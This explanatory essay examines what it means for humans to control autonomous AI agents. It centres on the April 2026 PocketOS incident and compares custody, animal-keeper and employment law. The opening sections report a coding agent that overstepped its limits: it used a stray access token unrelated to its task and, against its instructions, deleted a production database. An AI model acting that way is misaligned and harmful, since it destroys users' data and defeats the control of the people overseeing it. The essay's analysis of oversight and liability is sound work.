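# What it means for a human to be in control of an autonomous AI agent

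## An agent, its supervisor and the question of control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. Its supervisor is the person whose job is to control it while it works. Three fields have defined what such control requires. In civil law, the definition is used to decide who compensates the victims when a thing causes harm, and French law bases it on custody, or *garde*. In weapons policy, the purpose is to limit killing by machines, and many diplomats and campaigners now ask for "meaningful human control". In AI safety research, the purpose is to keep AI systems correctable once they are running. The definitions differ, but all of them are harder to apply to agents that act fast and for long stretches on their own, as an accident at a small software company in April 2026 illustrates.

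### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working on a routine task for the company. It was working in staging, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the agent encountered a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that held PocketOS's data.

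To do that, it needed an access token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds and didn't require anyone's confirmation. The command wiped the live production database, which held the customers' bookings, and apparently the backups on the same volume too.

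When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it said it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that the volume belonged only to staging. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model will write plausible reasons on request whether or not they match what produced the act. The text includes a rule against running destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. The agent plainly defeated the purpose of that rule, but it is less clear that it broke the rule as written, because a deletion at Railway is not a git command.

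On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, working from a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Sunday he reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirm that figure in the ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. According to the company's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the command had made the backups look unavailable on screen, but the data still existed.

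Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to narrow what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists several levels of access, from a whole account down to a single project and environment, and says this token had the broadest. Abdelwahab also concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required. So Crane seems to be wrong that no narrower token existed. He may still be right on the point that mattered most to him, because the narrower tokens differ in where they work, and nothing in Railway's list suggests that an ordinary one could change domains without also being able to delete volumes.

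The second gap was that Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion when a person deleted a volume through its web dashboard, but no time when a program did so through the API, the channel software uses to send Railway commands. Railway's documentation described this difference. An employee cited it in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, when explaining the difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to deletions made through the API. Crane's diagnosis, in an interview with ABC News, was that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop", meaning a human who must approve each action.

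### How an agent acts, and who stands around it

An agent like Cursor is built around a language model, which only produces text. Other software turns that text into action. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next request. This continues until the model stops or a person stops it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In such a loop, a failed login is another result to work around. Unless someone has built in a check, the agent handles a deliberate barrier much like an accidental one.

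Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever the model writes. They determine which files the agent can open, which commands the software will run, and which accounts its credentials unlock. Instructions are part of the text the model reads, and it may or may not follow them. PocketOS had instructed its agent to be careful, but the token permitted deletion, and the agent carried one out despite its instructions (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*).

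Several parties set those instructions and permissions. The developer builds the AI model or agent. Here, Anthropic built the model and the company behind Cursor built the tool around it. The deployer, in this case PocketOS, puts the agent to work for a purpose. The supervisor was whoever at PocketOS was in charge of the agent that afternoon. In a firm that small, the deployer and the supervisor are nearly the same people, but in a large company they may never meet. Brinsa divides responsibility similarly among developer, deployer and user, and warns that "developer" can cover several firms that each control a different part of the chain. Railway fits none of these roles because it neither built the agent nor put it to work, but its default settings determined how much damage one command could do.

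An agent's user is not always its supervisor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. When one agent hands work to a second, the first agent is the second's user, and perhaps no person knows that the second is running.

### Speed, volume and independence

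People who say agents are hard to supervise may be talking about how fast an agent acts, how many run at once, or how much each one does on its own. These put different demands on the supervisor, and any one of them can be extreme while the others are ordinary.

Speed is the number of actions per minute. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second, faster than anyone can read a log. But the PocketOS agent did its damage with one command, so a supervisor counting actions per minute would have had no warning. The more useful measure for a supervisor is the time to intervene, which runs from the first sign that something is wrong until the harm can no longer be undone.

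Volume is the number of agents working at the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. Some researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the far end of this scale, Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a coordinating program that takes tasks from a queue and turns them into continuous work, while the person steps in only when something fails. Osmani calls this "management by exception". It relies on failures being detectable, but the PocketOS deletion looked to Railway like a valid request that had succeeded.

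An agent's independence has two parts, the length of the task and the freedom to choose the means. The standard measure of length is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In early 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

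The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs or how often people leave it alone. Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. Udinmwen reports, from OpenAI's internal data, a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours done without human help. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs and about 25% for complex programming of the software that runs the models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at a success rate of 80%, task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents manage internally, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage. Both sets of figures can be right because they describe different work. A supervisor should probably plan for an agent that can work alone for a long time and still fail often.

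The best public record of how people use agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That interpretation is reasonable, though an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment.

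Freedom to choose the means is harder to measure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The essay ranks agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this scale, a weak agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. The PocketOS agent had a routine task. It had independence because nobody had told it how to deal with a bad credential and nothing stopped it from picking the worst way, not because the task was long.

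### Four things that "control" can name

Being in control of an outcome can mean causing it, being able to change it, having the right to decide it, or being accountable for it. One person often has all four kinds of control. A driver who scrapes a gatepost turned the wheel, could have braked, was free to choose the route and has to pay for the paint. At PocketOS that Friday, different parties had the four kinds of control, and one kind passed from one party to another during the afternoon.

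Before the agent started, PocketOS had the right to decide what its software could access. In principle it also had the power, since it could have kept the token off its computers. But Crane did not know what the token could do, and definitions of control differ on whether a person can control a danger they do not know about. Railway knew in general what its tokens could do, but had no way of knowing that this one was in a file an agent could access.

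Between the failed login and the command, the agent caused what happened, in the sense that its output selected the deletion. The right to decide stayed with PocketOS, which had not asked for any deletion. The power to change the outcome depended on the set-up. Until the command was sent, someone watching the screen could have stopped the agent, as could a setting that required approval for each command. Railway then carried out the command because the token was valid. Railway's API treats a valid token as proof that the owner has authorised the request, so it treated the agent's ability to delete the data as PocketOS's decision to do so.

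From that moment, only Railway could change the outcome. It had off-site copies all weekend, including the 30 hours when it could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A deletion that looked permanent to the supervisor was reversible for someone else, which makes irreversible actions difficult to count. Anthropic's study found that only 0.8% of a sample of almost a million agent actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying. The PocketOS case suggests that whether an action can be reversed often depends on more than the action itself. A deletion made from the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion made through the API looked final to the customer until Railway checked its disaster backups and found it could be reversed.

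Control also involves having to answer for what the agent does. Crane answered to his customers and accepted part of the blame. In a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reprints, he said, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He blamed his suppliers for the rest, and asked whether a driver is at fault when the airbags they paid for don't exist. Many users on X thought Crane was at fault, as Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway changed its product. Days after the accident, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, according to its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

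Regulators may refuse to accept "the agent did it" as an answer. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa, who reports the speech, adds that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports this position. If the agent can't be held responsible, there are still four companies that might be. PocketOS was the one that answered to the rental businesses that weekend, for a deletion it had not chosen and could not reverse. Railway, which most of those businesses had probably never heard of, could reverse it.

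## Control as custody of a thing

On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, a traveller could have arrived to collect a car and found that the rental desk had no record of the booking. That traveller had no contract with PocketOS and might have struggled to prove that anyone there was careless. For people in this position, French law makes the custodian of a thing pay for the harm it causes, even if the custodian did nothing wrong. *Custodian's Liability* (Wagner, 2012) defines the custodian as the person who has the thing's *usage, direction et contrôle* (use, direction and control).

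According to UNJF, a French provider of online law courses, the victim has to show damage, a thing that caused it, and a person who had custody of that thing. The thing does not have to be dangerous or defective. Wagner explains that proof of due care does not help the custodian. The custodian escapes liability only by showing that the harm came from an external event that was unforeseeable and unavoidable. If the victim was careless, the custodian usually pays less but is still liable.

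The legal concept of custody defines control in order to identify someone who must pay compensation. Many of the leading French cases involve people who had lost control of a thing or never understood it, which is why lawyers now try to apply those cases to AI.

### The boiler and the lorry

Article 1384 of the French Civil Code, now article 1242, makes people responsible for damage done by things in their custody. According to Wagner, the drafters included this phrase only to introduce the articles that followed, on animals and buildings. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, made it a rule in its own right. The boiler of a towboat had exploded and fatally injured a man who worked there, and the court presumed that his employer was at fault, although nobody could show it.

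An employer could still avoid liability by proving that he had taken care. The court removed that defence in 1930 in the *Jand'heur* case, in which a lorry had seriously injured a pedestrian. Victims had previously had to prove fault, which became very difficult once machines were causing so much of the damage, according to mafr.fr's teaching notes, *Jurisprudence. Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand’heur*.

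The lower court had thought that the article did not cover a lorry with a driver, because the harm was then the act of a person rather than of a thing. The Cour de cassation answered that liability comes from having custody of the thing, whether or not a human hand is moving it. Lawyers in 1930 were therefore arguing about machines with a driver and thought the case of a machine that did harm with nobody steering it was easy, whereas with AI they argue about machines that have no driver.

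### The stolen car

On the night of 24 December 1929, Claude Franck parked his father's car in a street in Nancy. Somebody stole it and, later that night, ran over and killed a postman named Connot. The thief was never found. Connot's family sued the father, Dr Franck, as custodian of the car.

Custody here could mean legal custody, which comes from a right or duty over the thing and survives a theft, or factual custody, which comes from actual power over the thing and passes to the thief. The family relied on legal custody, and in 1936 a chamber of the Cour de cassation agreed with them. The appeal court that reheard the case refused to follow that decision. On 2 December 1941 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation ruled for Dr Franck, because he had lost the use, direction and control of his car and so no longer had custody of it.

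The judgment gives hardly any other reason. The usual justification is that a custodian should be someone who could have prevented the harm. *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes* (Vermeys, 2018) quotes the jurist Jean Carbonnier, who wrote that a custodian must be able to watch and master every element of the thing, because only then can he prevent the damage. When care is no defence, it is harsh to hold a person liable if they could have done nothing at the time. Legal custody would also have made Dr Franck liable for harm done by a criminal acting against his wishes.

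The loss fell on the Connot family. They had a legal claim against the new custodian, but nobody knew who he was. They could have tried to prove that the Francks had been careless with the car, but *Jand'heur* had freed victims from having to prove carelessness eleven years earlier.

The Supreme Court of East Cameroon let the opposite result stand in 1972, under the same article. A man had lent his car to someone whose nephew then stole it. The appeal court held that a theft frees the owner only if he proves that it was inevitable. This owner could not, because his car had no security key, which the judges thought exceptionally negligent. The Supreme Court treated custody as a question of fact for the lower court and left the decision alone. AHJUCAF (2023), an association of French-speaking supreme courts, reproduces the ruling. Under the appeal court's approach, the owner's negligence matters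 again, but the owner bears the burden of proof.

France later protected road victims by statute. In *Assurance automobile*, a written question to the justice minister, the member of parliament Dousset describes the law of 5 July 1985 as compensating victims when the vehicle was stolen. It could even cover a thief who was hurt as a passenger after letting someone else drive. Because the statute gave victims another source of money, the courts did not have to change what custody meant.

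Custody also requires the right kind of actual power over a thing. In a 1956 case reprinted in the Revue générale du droit, the police called a doctor to a hotel where gas had overcome the owners, and the building exploded and injured him. The Cour de cassation held that the police did not have custody of the building, because a custodian has the use of a thing and the power to watch and control it. The doctor still got compensation from the state under public law because he had been helping a public service.

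### The oxygen cylinder and the stick

A car thief takes over nearly everything about the car that matters to an accident, but a carrier who delivers a sealed gas cylinder takes over less. In the liquid oxygen case, which the Cour de cassation decided on 5 January 1956, a cylinder of compressed oxygen exploded during delivery and injured people. The carrier was handling the cylinder, but the producer had filled and prepared it. The court told the lower judges to ask whether the holder had the use of the thing and also the power to watch and control all its elements.

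Lawyers describe the result as a split between two kinds of custody. Meunier (2026) cites the scholar Berthold Goldman for the distinction in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis at the University of Liège. The maker has custody of the thing's structure, meaning its internal properties, while the user has custody of its behaviour, meaning how it is handled. For example, the maker pays if a cylinder bursts because of a flaw in the metal, but the person carrying it pays if they drop it on a passer-by's foot.

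Other rulings required very little for a person to count as a custodian. In 1964 the Cour de cassation held a driver named Trichard liable for an accident during an epileptic seizure, reasoning that a temporary loss of one's faculties is not an external event. In 1984 it held that a three-year-old, Éric Gabillet, had custody of the stick he was holding when he fell and blinded a playmate in one eye. The judges did not have to ask whether he could understand what he was doing.

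A toddler can be the custodian of a stick, even though a professional carrier may not be the custodian of a cylinder. The two rulings are consistent if custody depends on power over the thing and not on the custodian's state of mind. Nobody but the child had hold of the stick, while the producer had a power over the inside of the cylinder that the carrier lacked. Ignorance therefore helps a custodian only when somebody else has the power the custodian lacks. Under these rulings, Crane's ignorance of what his token could do would not have been enough to free him. He would have had to show that the power to prevent the deletion lay with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

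### Whether software is a thing

Lawyers raise two objections to calling anyone the custodian of an AI agent. The first is that software is not a thing, and the second is that nobody controls something that acts by itself. The strength of the first objection depends on the country. All five rules below come from the French rule or resemble it.

| Rule | Things it covers | What the victim proves | What frees the custodian |
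|---|---|---|---|
| France, article 1242 | Things of any kind | The thing caused the harm | An external event, unforeseeable and unavoidable |
| Italy, article 2051 | Things in custody | The thing caused the harm | Proof that the harm came from coincidence |
| Belgium, article 6.16 | Corporeal things only | A defect in the thing caused the harm | Absence of a defect, but not proof of care |
| Quebec, article 1465 | Things that cause harm by an "autonomous act" | The thing's autonomous act caused the harm | Proof of having committed no fault |
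| United Arab Emirates, article 271 | Machinery, and things that need special care | The thing caused the harm | Proof that the harm was not preventable |

Belgium's new article, in force since 1 January 2025, applies only to corporeal things, meaning things with a physical body. Meunier reports that the bill of March 2023 said only "things", and that members of parliament added the restriction by amendment to "clarify" it. The article still covers a self-driving car or a surgical robot, because the software runs inside a physical object, but it does not cover a chatbot or a coding agent. The PocketOS agent ran on a computer, which is a physical object, but nothing was wrong with the computer. Victims of pure software in Belgium have to rely on other law, mainly the law on defective products.

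Abdou (2025), in *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE*, answers this objection by pointing out that Article 316 of the UAE's 1985 civil code used the word "things" without limiting it to physical ones, and that lawyers there give a general word its general meaning unless a text restricts it. Older writers thought only of physical objects, but Abdou argues that this was because nobody in 1985 could foresee software that acts on its own.

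A new civil code replaced the 1985 code entirely on 1 June 2026 and renumbered the articles, according to ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026). Article 316 is now a rule about settling debts, and the rule on custody has moved to Article 271. The English text in *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025) still refers to "things that require special care", with no mention of a physical body. This helps Abdou's case, because the lawmakers of 2025 certainly knew about AI and rewrote the whole code without adding the restriction that Belgium had just adopted.

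Quebec's rule covers the "autonomous act" of a thing, which seems to fit AI agents, but Vermeys warns that the phrase has historically referred to movement, not thought. Courts and commentators looked for harm that a thing caused by its own motion, without direct human intervention. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian easily qualifies, but a chatbot that defames someone is harder to fit in. Vermeys argues that the chatbot should qualify too, because commentators also accept that a thing is dynamic if it played an active part in the harm, and because the article itself does not mention movement. On that reading, an agent's deletion command would also count, since it played an active part in the harm and no person typed it.

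### Whether anyone has custody of what acts by itself

The objection about control is harder to answer. Vermeys asks how a user could master the "internal secrets" of a system whose code is unknown and often a trade secret. The programmer is not an obvious custodian either, because a system that learns from new data goes beyond what its programmer put into it. Meunier adds that control is split among several parties. The provider chooses the architecture and the training data, the deployer connects the system to its business and may train it further, and the user shapes each output through requests. None of them has use, direction and control together.

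By this reasoning, though, nobody had custody of the towboat's boiler either, since its owner was not controlling it when it exploded. The court still made him pay, because it was his boiler to run. Dr Franck escaped liability because another person had taken the car from him. When a thing does something its custodian did not want, custody does not pass to anyone else, and the French courts have treated this as the ordinary case for liability since 1896. They look for a standing power over the thing, which does not have to extend to every event. PocketOS had that kind of power over its agent, because it set the task, used the agent for its own business and could shut it down.

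Part of the objection also applies only to systems that keep learning after deployment. The language model behind the PocketOS agent did not retrain itself during the job. It responded unexpectedly to an unexpected login failure. An old boiler can also be hard to predict, but far more can go wrong with an agent. A boiler can leak or burst, while an agent with a command line and a stray token can do almost anything the token allows.

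Under the split between structure and behaviour, the developer of an AI agent would answer for the model and the deployer for how it was used. Meunier thinks this fails in practice because nobody can separate the model's contribution to a wrong output from that of the data it processed in use. This is probably true of the agent's guess that the volume belonged to staging, but it is less convincing for the rest of the accident. Nobody needs to look inside a neural network to establish who created the token, where it was stored and why Railway did not ask for confirmation.

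Meunier also considers shared custody, in which provider and deployer would each owe the victim the full amount and settle up between themselves afterwards, so the victim would not have to work out who was in control. The thesis uses Belgian rulings on the common parts of apartment buildings as precedent. But in the 2010 ruling it cites, the custodian was the association of co-owners, a single body with the power to manage the building, and nobody has comparable power over Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway together.

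Belgian case law may support treating the deployer as the custodian more readily than Meunier suggests. In *Cour de cassation, 1re chambre, 20 mars 2003* (2006), the court described a custodian as someone who uses a thing on their own account, or enjoys or keeps it, with the power to supervise and direct it. Someone who had borrowed a defective thing while the owner was away did not qualify. Unlike that borrower, a company that pays for an agent and sets it to work on its own systems is using it on its own account. A claim against the company would still fail, because Belgium restricts the rule to corporeal things.

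The closest parallel to *Franck* is an agent that an outsider has taken over. In 2016 hostile users flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive material, and within a day it was posting racist messages. Vermeys sees this as a security failure by the programmers, who had let strangers influence the system so directly. Under factual custody, one could argue that the strangers had become Tay's custodians, which would leave the victims with claims against anonymous people, as it did the Connot family. But Microsoft could still switch Tay off, and did so after a few hours, whereas Dr Franck had no such power over his car. People who hijack software often share control of it with the owner, so a test that assigns custody to one person works poorly in these cases.

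Even a victim who gets past both objections can lose in Quebec, where the custodian only has to prove that he committed no fault. Vermeys thinks this would be fairly easy, since nobody expects a reasonably careful person to master a neural network's complexity. That is true of faults in the network, but a court could also look at the set-up and ask whether a careful person would leave a live credential where an agent can find it, which Crane himself called a mistake.

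Italy's rule is tougher. Wagner describes it as a presumption of fault that the custodian cannot rebut, with coincidence as the only defence. A court would probably reject a deployer's claim that a bad output was a coincidence. Chance plays some part in most of what a language model writes, but occasional bad outputs are to be expected from such a system. Italy has a separate rule for dangerous activities, under which the defendant can escape liability by proving due care. A victim there may therefore do better by suing over a thing in someone's custody than by arguing that AI agents are dangerous.

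### Abdou's return to legal custody

Abdou accepts the objection about control as it applies to factual custody. UAE courts have required a custodian to have actual power to use, direct and control the thing for their own benefit, and he thinks this makes it impossible to hold anyone liable as the custodian of an autonomous AI system. He proposes returning to legal custody, which the Cour de cassation rejected in *Franck*. The operator of an AI system would have a legal duty to keep it from harming others, whether or not they physically controlled it.

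Abdou's argument rests on property law. Ownership once meant physical power over an object, but the law now recognises ownership of patents and other things that nobody can hold. The inventor of an AI system can decide whether to run it, defend it in court, and sell or destroy it. Abdou concludes that people can own AI systems and have legal control over them, and that this legal control is enough for custody.

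This shows that a person can have rights over something with no physical form, which is a good answer to the claim that software is not a thing. But it does little to solve the problem of control. The worry about an agent is that it chooses its own steps, and it would still do so inside a robot that its owner could touch. A patent, which also has no physical form, doesn't raise this worry because it takes no steps of its own.

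The powers that Abdou lists also belong to the inventor, but he wants to make the operator liable, and he counts anyone who exploits the system as its operator. PocketOS could use Claude Opus 4.6, stop using it, and decide what it had access to, but could not sell or destroy it. Anthropic has legal custody if custody follows ownership, but PocketOS has it if custody follows the decision to put the system to work. Abdou clearly wants the second result, since he describes a liability in which the burden goes with the benefit, and PocketOS received the benefit of the agent's work.

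The UAE rule also requires that the thing need special care. Abdou says that autonomous AI systems always need it because their behaviour is hard to predict. The example given is AI traffic lights, where a failed sensor could cause a disaster. This is convincing for traffic lights, but an agent that can only read a calendar is just as autonomous and much less dangerous. The need for care seems to depend more on an agent's permissions than on its autonomy.

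The proposal's biggest weakness is that Abdou would let operators avoid liability by proving an external cause, and his examples include manufacturing defects and programming errors. Almost anything an AI agent does wrong could be described as one or the other. The French rule has less of this problem, because a flaw inside the thing is hard to call an external event. Abdou expects operators to avoid liability more often with AI than with other things, so he adds compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund for victims whom neither the operator nor an insurer has to pay. He would also cap what operators owe, except when they cause harm on purpose.

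### Control or the bill

Legal custody is a poor description of control because it doesn't change with the amount of control. If PocketOS had made its agent wait for approval before every command, the agent's supervisor would have had more control over each step, but PocketOS would have had legal custody on the same terms. The French version has much the same problem, since it gives a three-year-old with a stick as much custody as an adult who knows what the stick can do.

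Legal custody captures only the decisions made before the agent starts, when a deployer chooses whether to run it and which accounts it can reach. These choices are real power, and making the deployer liable gives it a reason to choose well. Abdou expects insurance to work the same way, because operators would pay lower premiums for more reliable systems. But the deployer would owe the same amount whether it chose carefully or badly, so liability mostly determines who pays and doesn't show whether anyone was in control.

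Wagner notes that German and English law have no general liability for custodians. Liability there depends on whether someone was at fault or was carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. Two projects to harmonise European law chose the same approach, and Wagner expects liability for mere custody to remain peculiar to France. The German and English approach would suit a deployer whose agent does routine office work, but the traveller left without a booking would have to prove that somebody was careless.

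One rule in the new UAE code can require a custodian to act before any harm is done. Under Article 272 of the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law*, people threatened by a building, an animal, machinery or a thing that needs special care can require its guardian or owner to take precautions. If the guardian takes too long, they can ask a court for permission to take the precautions themselves at the guardian's expense, and in an emergency they don't need permission. A PocketOS customer who had somehow learned about the token in March could have used a rule like this to demand its removal, but there was no time to do so once the agent had found the token on 24 April.

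## Control as charge over something that acts for itself: animals, employees and self-driving cars

The French rule of custody applies equally to a lorry and to a stick held by a toddler. Other branches of law start from the fact that some things act for themselves, because they have a will or a program of their own. Lawyers looking for a model for AI agents have turned to the law on animals, the law on employees and other human agents, and Britain's law on self-driving cars. Under each, a person can be in charge without controlling every movement, but the laws differ on what counts as being in charge and when it ends.

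### Keeping an animal

England's *Animals Act 1971* puts a keeper in charge of an animal. A person is a keeper if they own or possess the animal, or if they head a household where a child under 16 does, whether or not the animal obeys them.

A keeper's liability for harm depends on the animal's species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its unrestrained adults are likely to cause severe damage or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was strong.

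For other species, the victim must also show that the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe. That likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that normally appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, must have known of the characteristic.

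Before the Act, judges sorted animals into wild and tame. Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, describes a 1940 case in which a camel at a London zoo crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. The court classed camels as domestic because people all over the world use them to carry loads. The visitor lost because the zoo did not know that this camel was dangerous.

The words about particular circumstances have mattered a great deal. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three horses escaped from their field and one collided with a car. The keepers had not been negligent, but the House of Lords held them liable, by a majority of three to two, as Mulheron notes. They were liable because horses, though they do not usually bolt, do so when terrified, and the keepers knew that.

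An AI agent is more like these horses than like a tiger. A coding agent edits files harmlessly most of the time, but it may improvise when something blocks it, as the PocketOS agent did when a login failed. A deployer who knows agents do this would be in much the same position as the horses' keepers. PocketOS had told its agent to be careful, which suggests the company knew in general what could happen.

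Animals that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in a group. Mulheron describes *Draper v Hodder*, a negligence case in which seven Jack Russell terriers ran onto a neighbour's property and bit an infant more than 100 times. No expert could find an earlier attack like it. The owner was still negligent. He knew the dogs roamed and scavenged as a pack, so he should have fenced them in. A deployer that runs many agents at once could face a similar argument, even if it tested each agent alone and found nothing wrong.

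American law has a similar division. The keeper of a wild animal is liable without proof of fault, but only for the sort of harm that such animals tend to do, according to the Maine judgment *Byram v. Main*. The keeper of a bear would automatically be liable for a mauling, but not for injuries to a motorist who ran into the bear on a dark road. The keeper of a domestic animal is liable without fault only if he knew, or had reason to know, that it had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence.

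In England, a keeper remains liable for an animal after it escapes. If nobody owns or possesses the animal, its last keeper remains the keeper until another person becomes one. A passer-by who takes in a stray to return it, or to stop it doing damage, does not become its keeper just by doing so. A person who held a wild animal captive may lose ownership when it escapes and still generally have to pay for the damage (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2024).

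The owner of a stolen dog is still a keeper because she still owns it, and the thief is a keeper as well. This is close to the opposite of the rule that freed Dr Franck from liability when a thief took his car. A rule like the one for dogs would suit cases where an outsider has hijacked an AI agent, since the victim could sue the deployer without showing that the deployer was still the only one in control.

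### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, proposes sorting AI agents the way people sort dogs and their wild relatives. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he ranks agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible person who can control them.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
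|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | Pit bull: AI systems in military use |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock, who developed the scheme with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, would apply different rules to each class. A bank's website could block any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also describes strays, agents that someone started for a task and then forgot about.

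Unlike an animal's species, an agent's place in this table can change. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so its class depends partly on its permissions, which can change in the middle of a job. The PocketOS agent was close to the Pomeranian class while it worked in staging. It moved to the pit bull class when it found the token, and its owner did not know. A deployer would have to classify an agent by everything it could reach, including credentials that nobody meant to give it.

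The wolf category also combines two situations that the law on animals separates. Nobody is liable when a wild wolf bites, but the keeper of a captive wolf faces the strictest form of liability. Somebody started each of these agents, either directly or through another agent. If that person remained the keeper until someone else took over, few agents would be truly wild, but many would have keepers whom victims could not find. Weinstock accepts that when one agent creates another, responsibility traditionally traces back to the maker of the first. He expects this connection to disappear when thousands of layers of agents report to each other, and suggests that the law may one day need to let people sue an AI system itself. Collars that identify the keeper would probably help victims more, because they would gain little by suing an AI system that has no money.

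### The right to direct an employee

An employee can understand an order, so the law can define control as the right to give one. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. The right is enough even if the employer never uses it.

The UK Supreme Court considered how far an employer must be able to intervene in its workers' work in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (2024). Professional Game Match Officials, which supplies referees for top English football competitions, denied that it employed those who refereed in their spare time. The company had little scope to intervene once a match was under way. The court held that an employer needs only a "sufficient framework of control", which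 does not require a legal right or a practical ability to step in during the work. HSF Kramer's *Full time result in employment status dispute* reports the court's comparison with a hospital manager, who can control a surgeon without having the expertise to intervene in an operation.

The framework here consisted of a fitness protocol, match-day procedures, a code of conduct, and assessments that could lead to a referee losing a place on the list or affect end-of-season payments. Littleton Chambers' *Full time for part time referees* quotes the judge, Lord Richards, as finding that the assessments, though made after the match, helped the company control what referees did during it. The obligations ran from when a referee accepted a match until the match report was submitted. Control of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for employment, so the court sent the case back to a tribunal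 to decide whether the referees were employees.

Many companies run AI agents in roughly this way. They set rules beforehand and check the results afterwards, and often nobody could usefully intervene while the agent is working.

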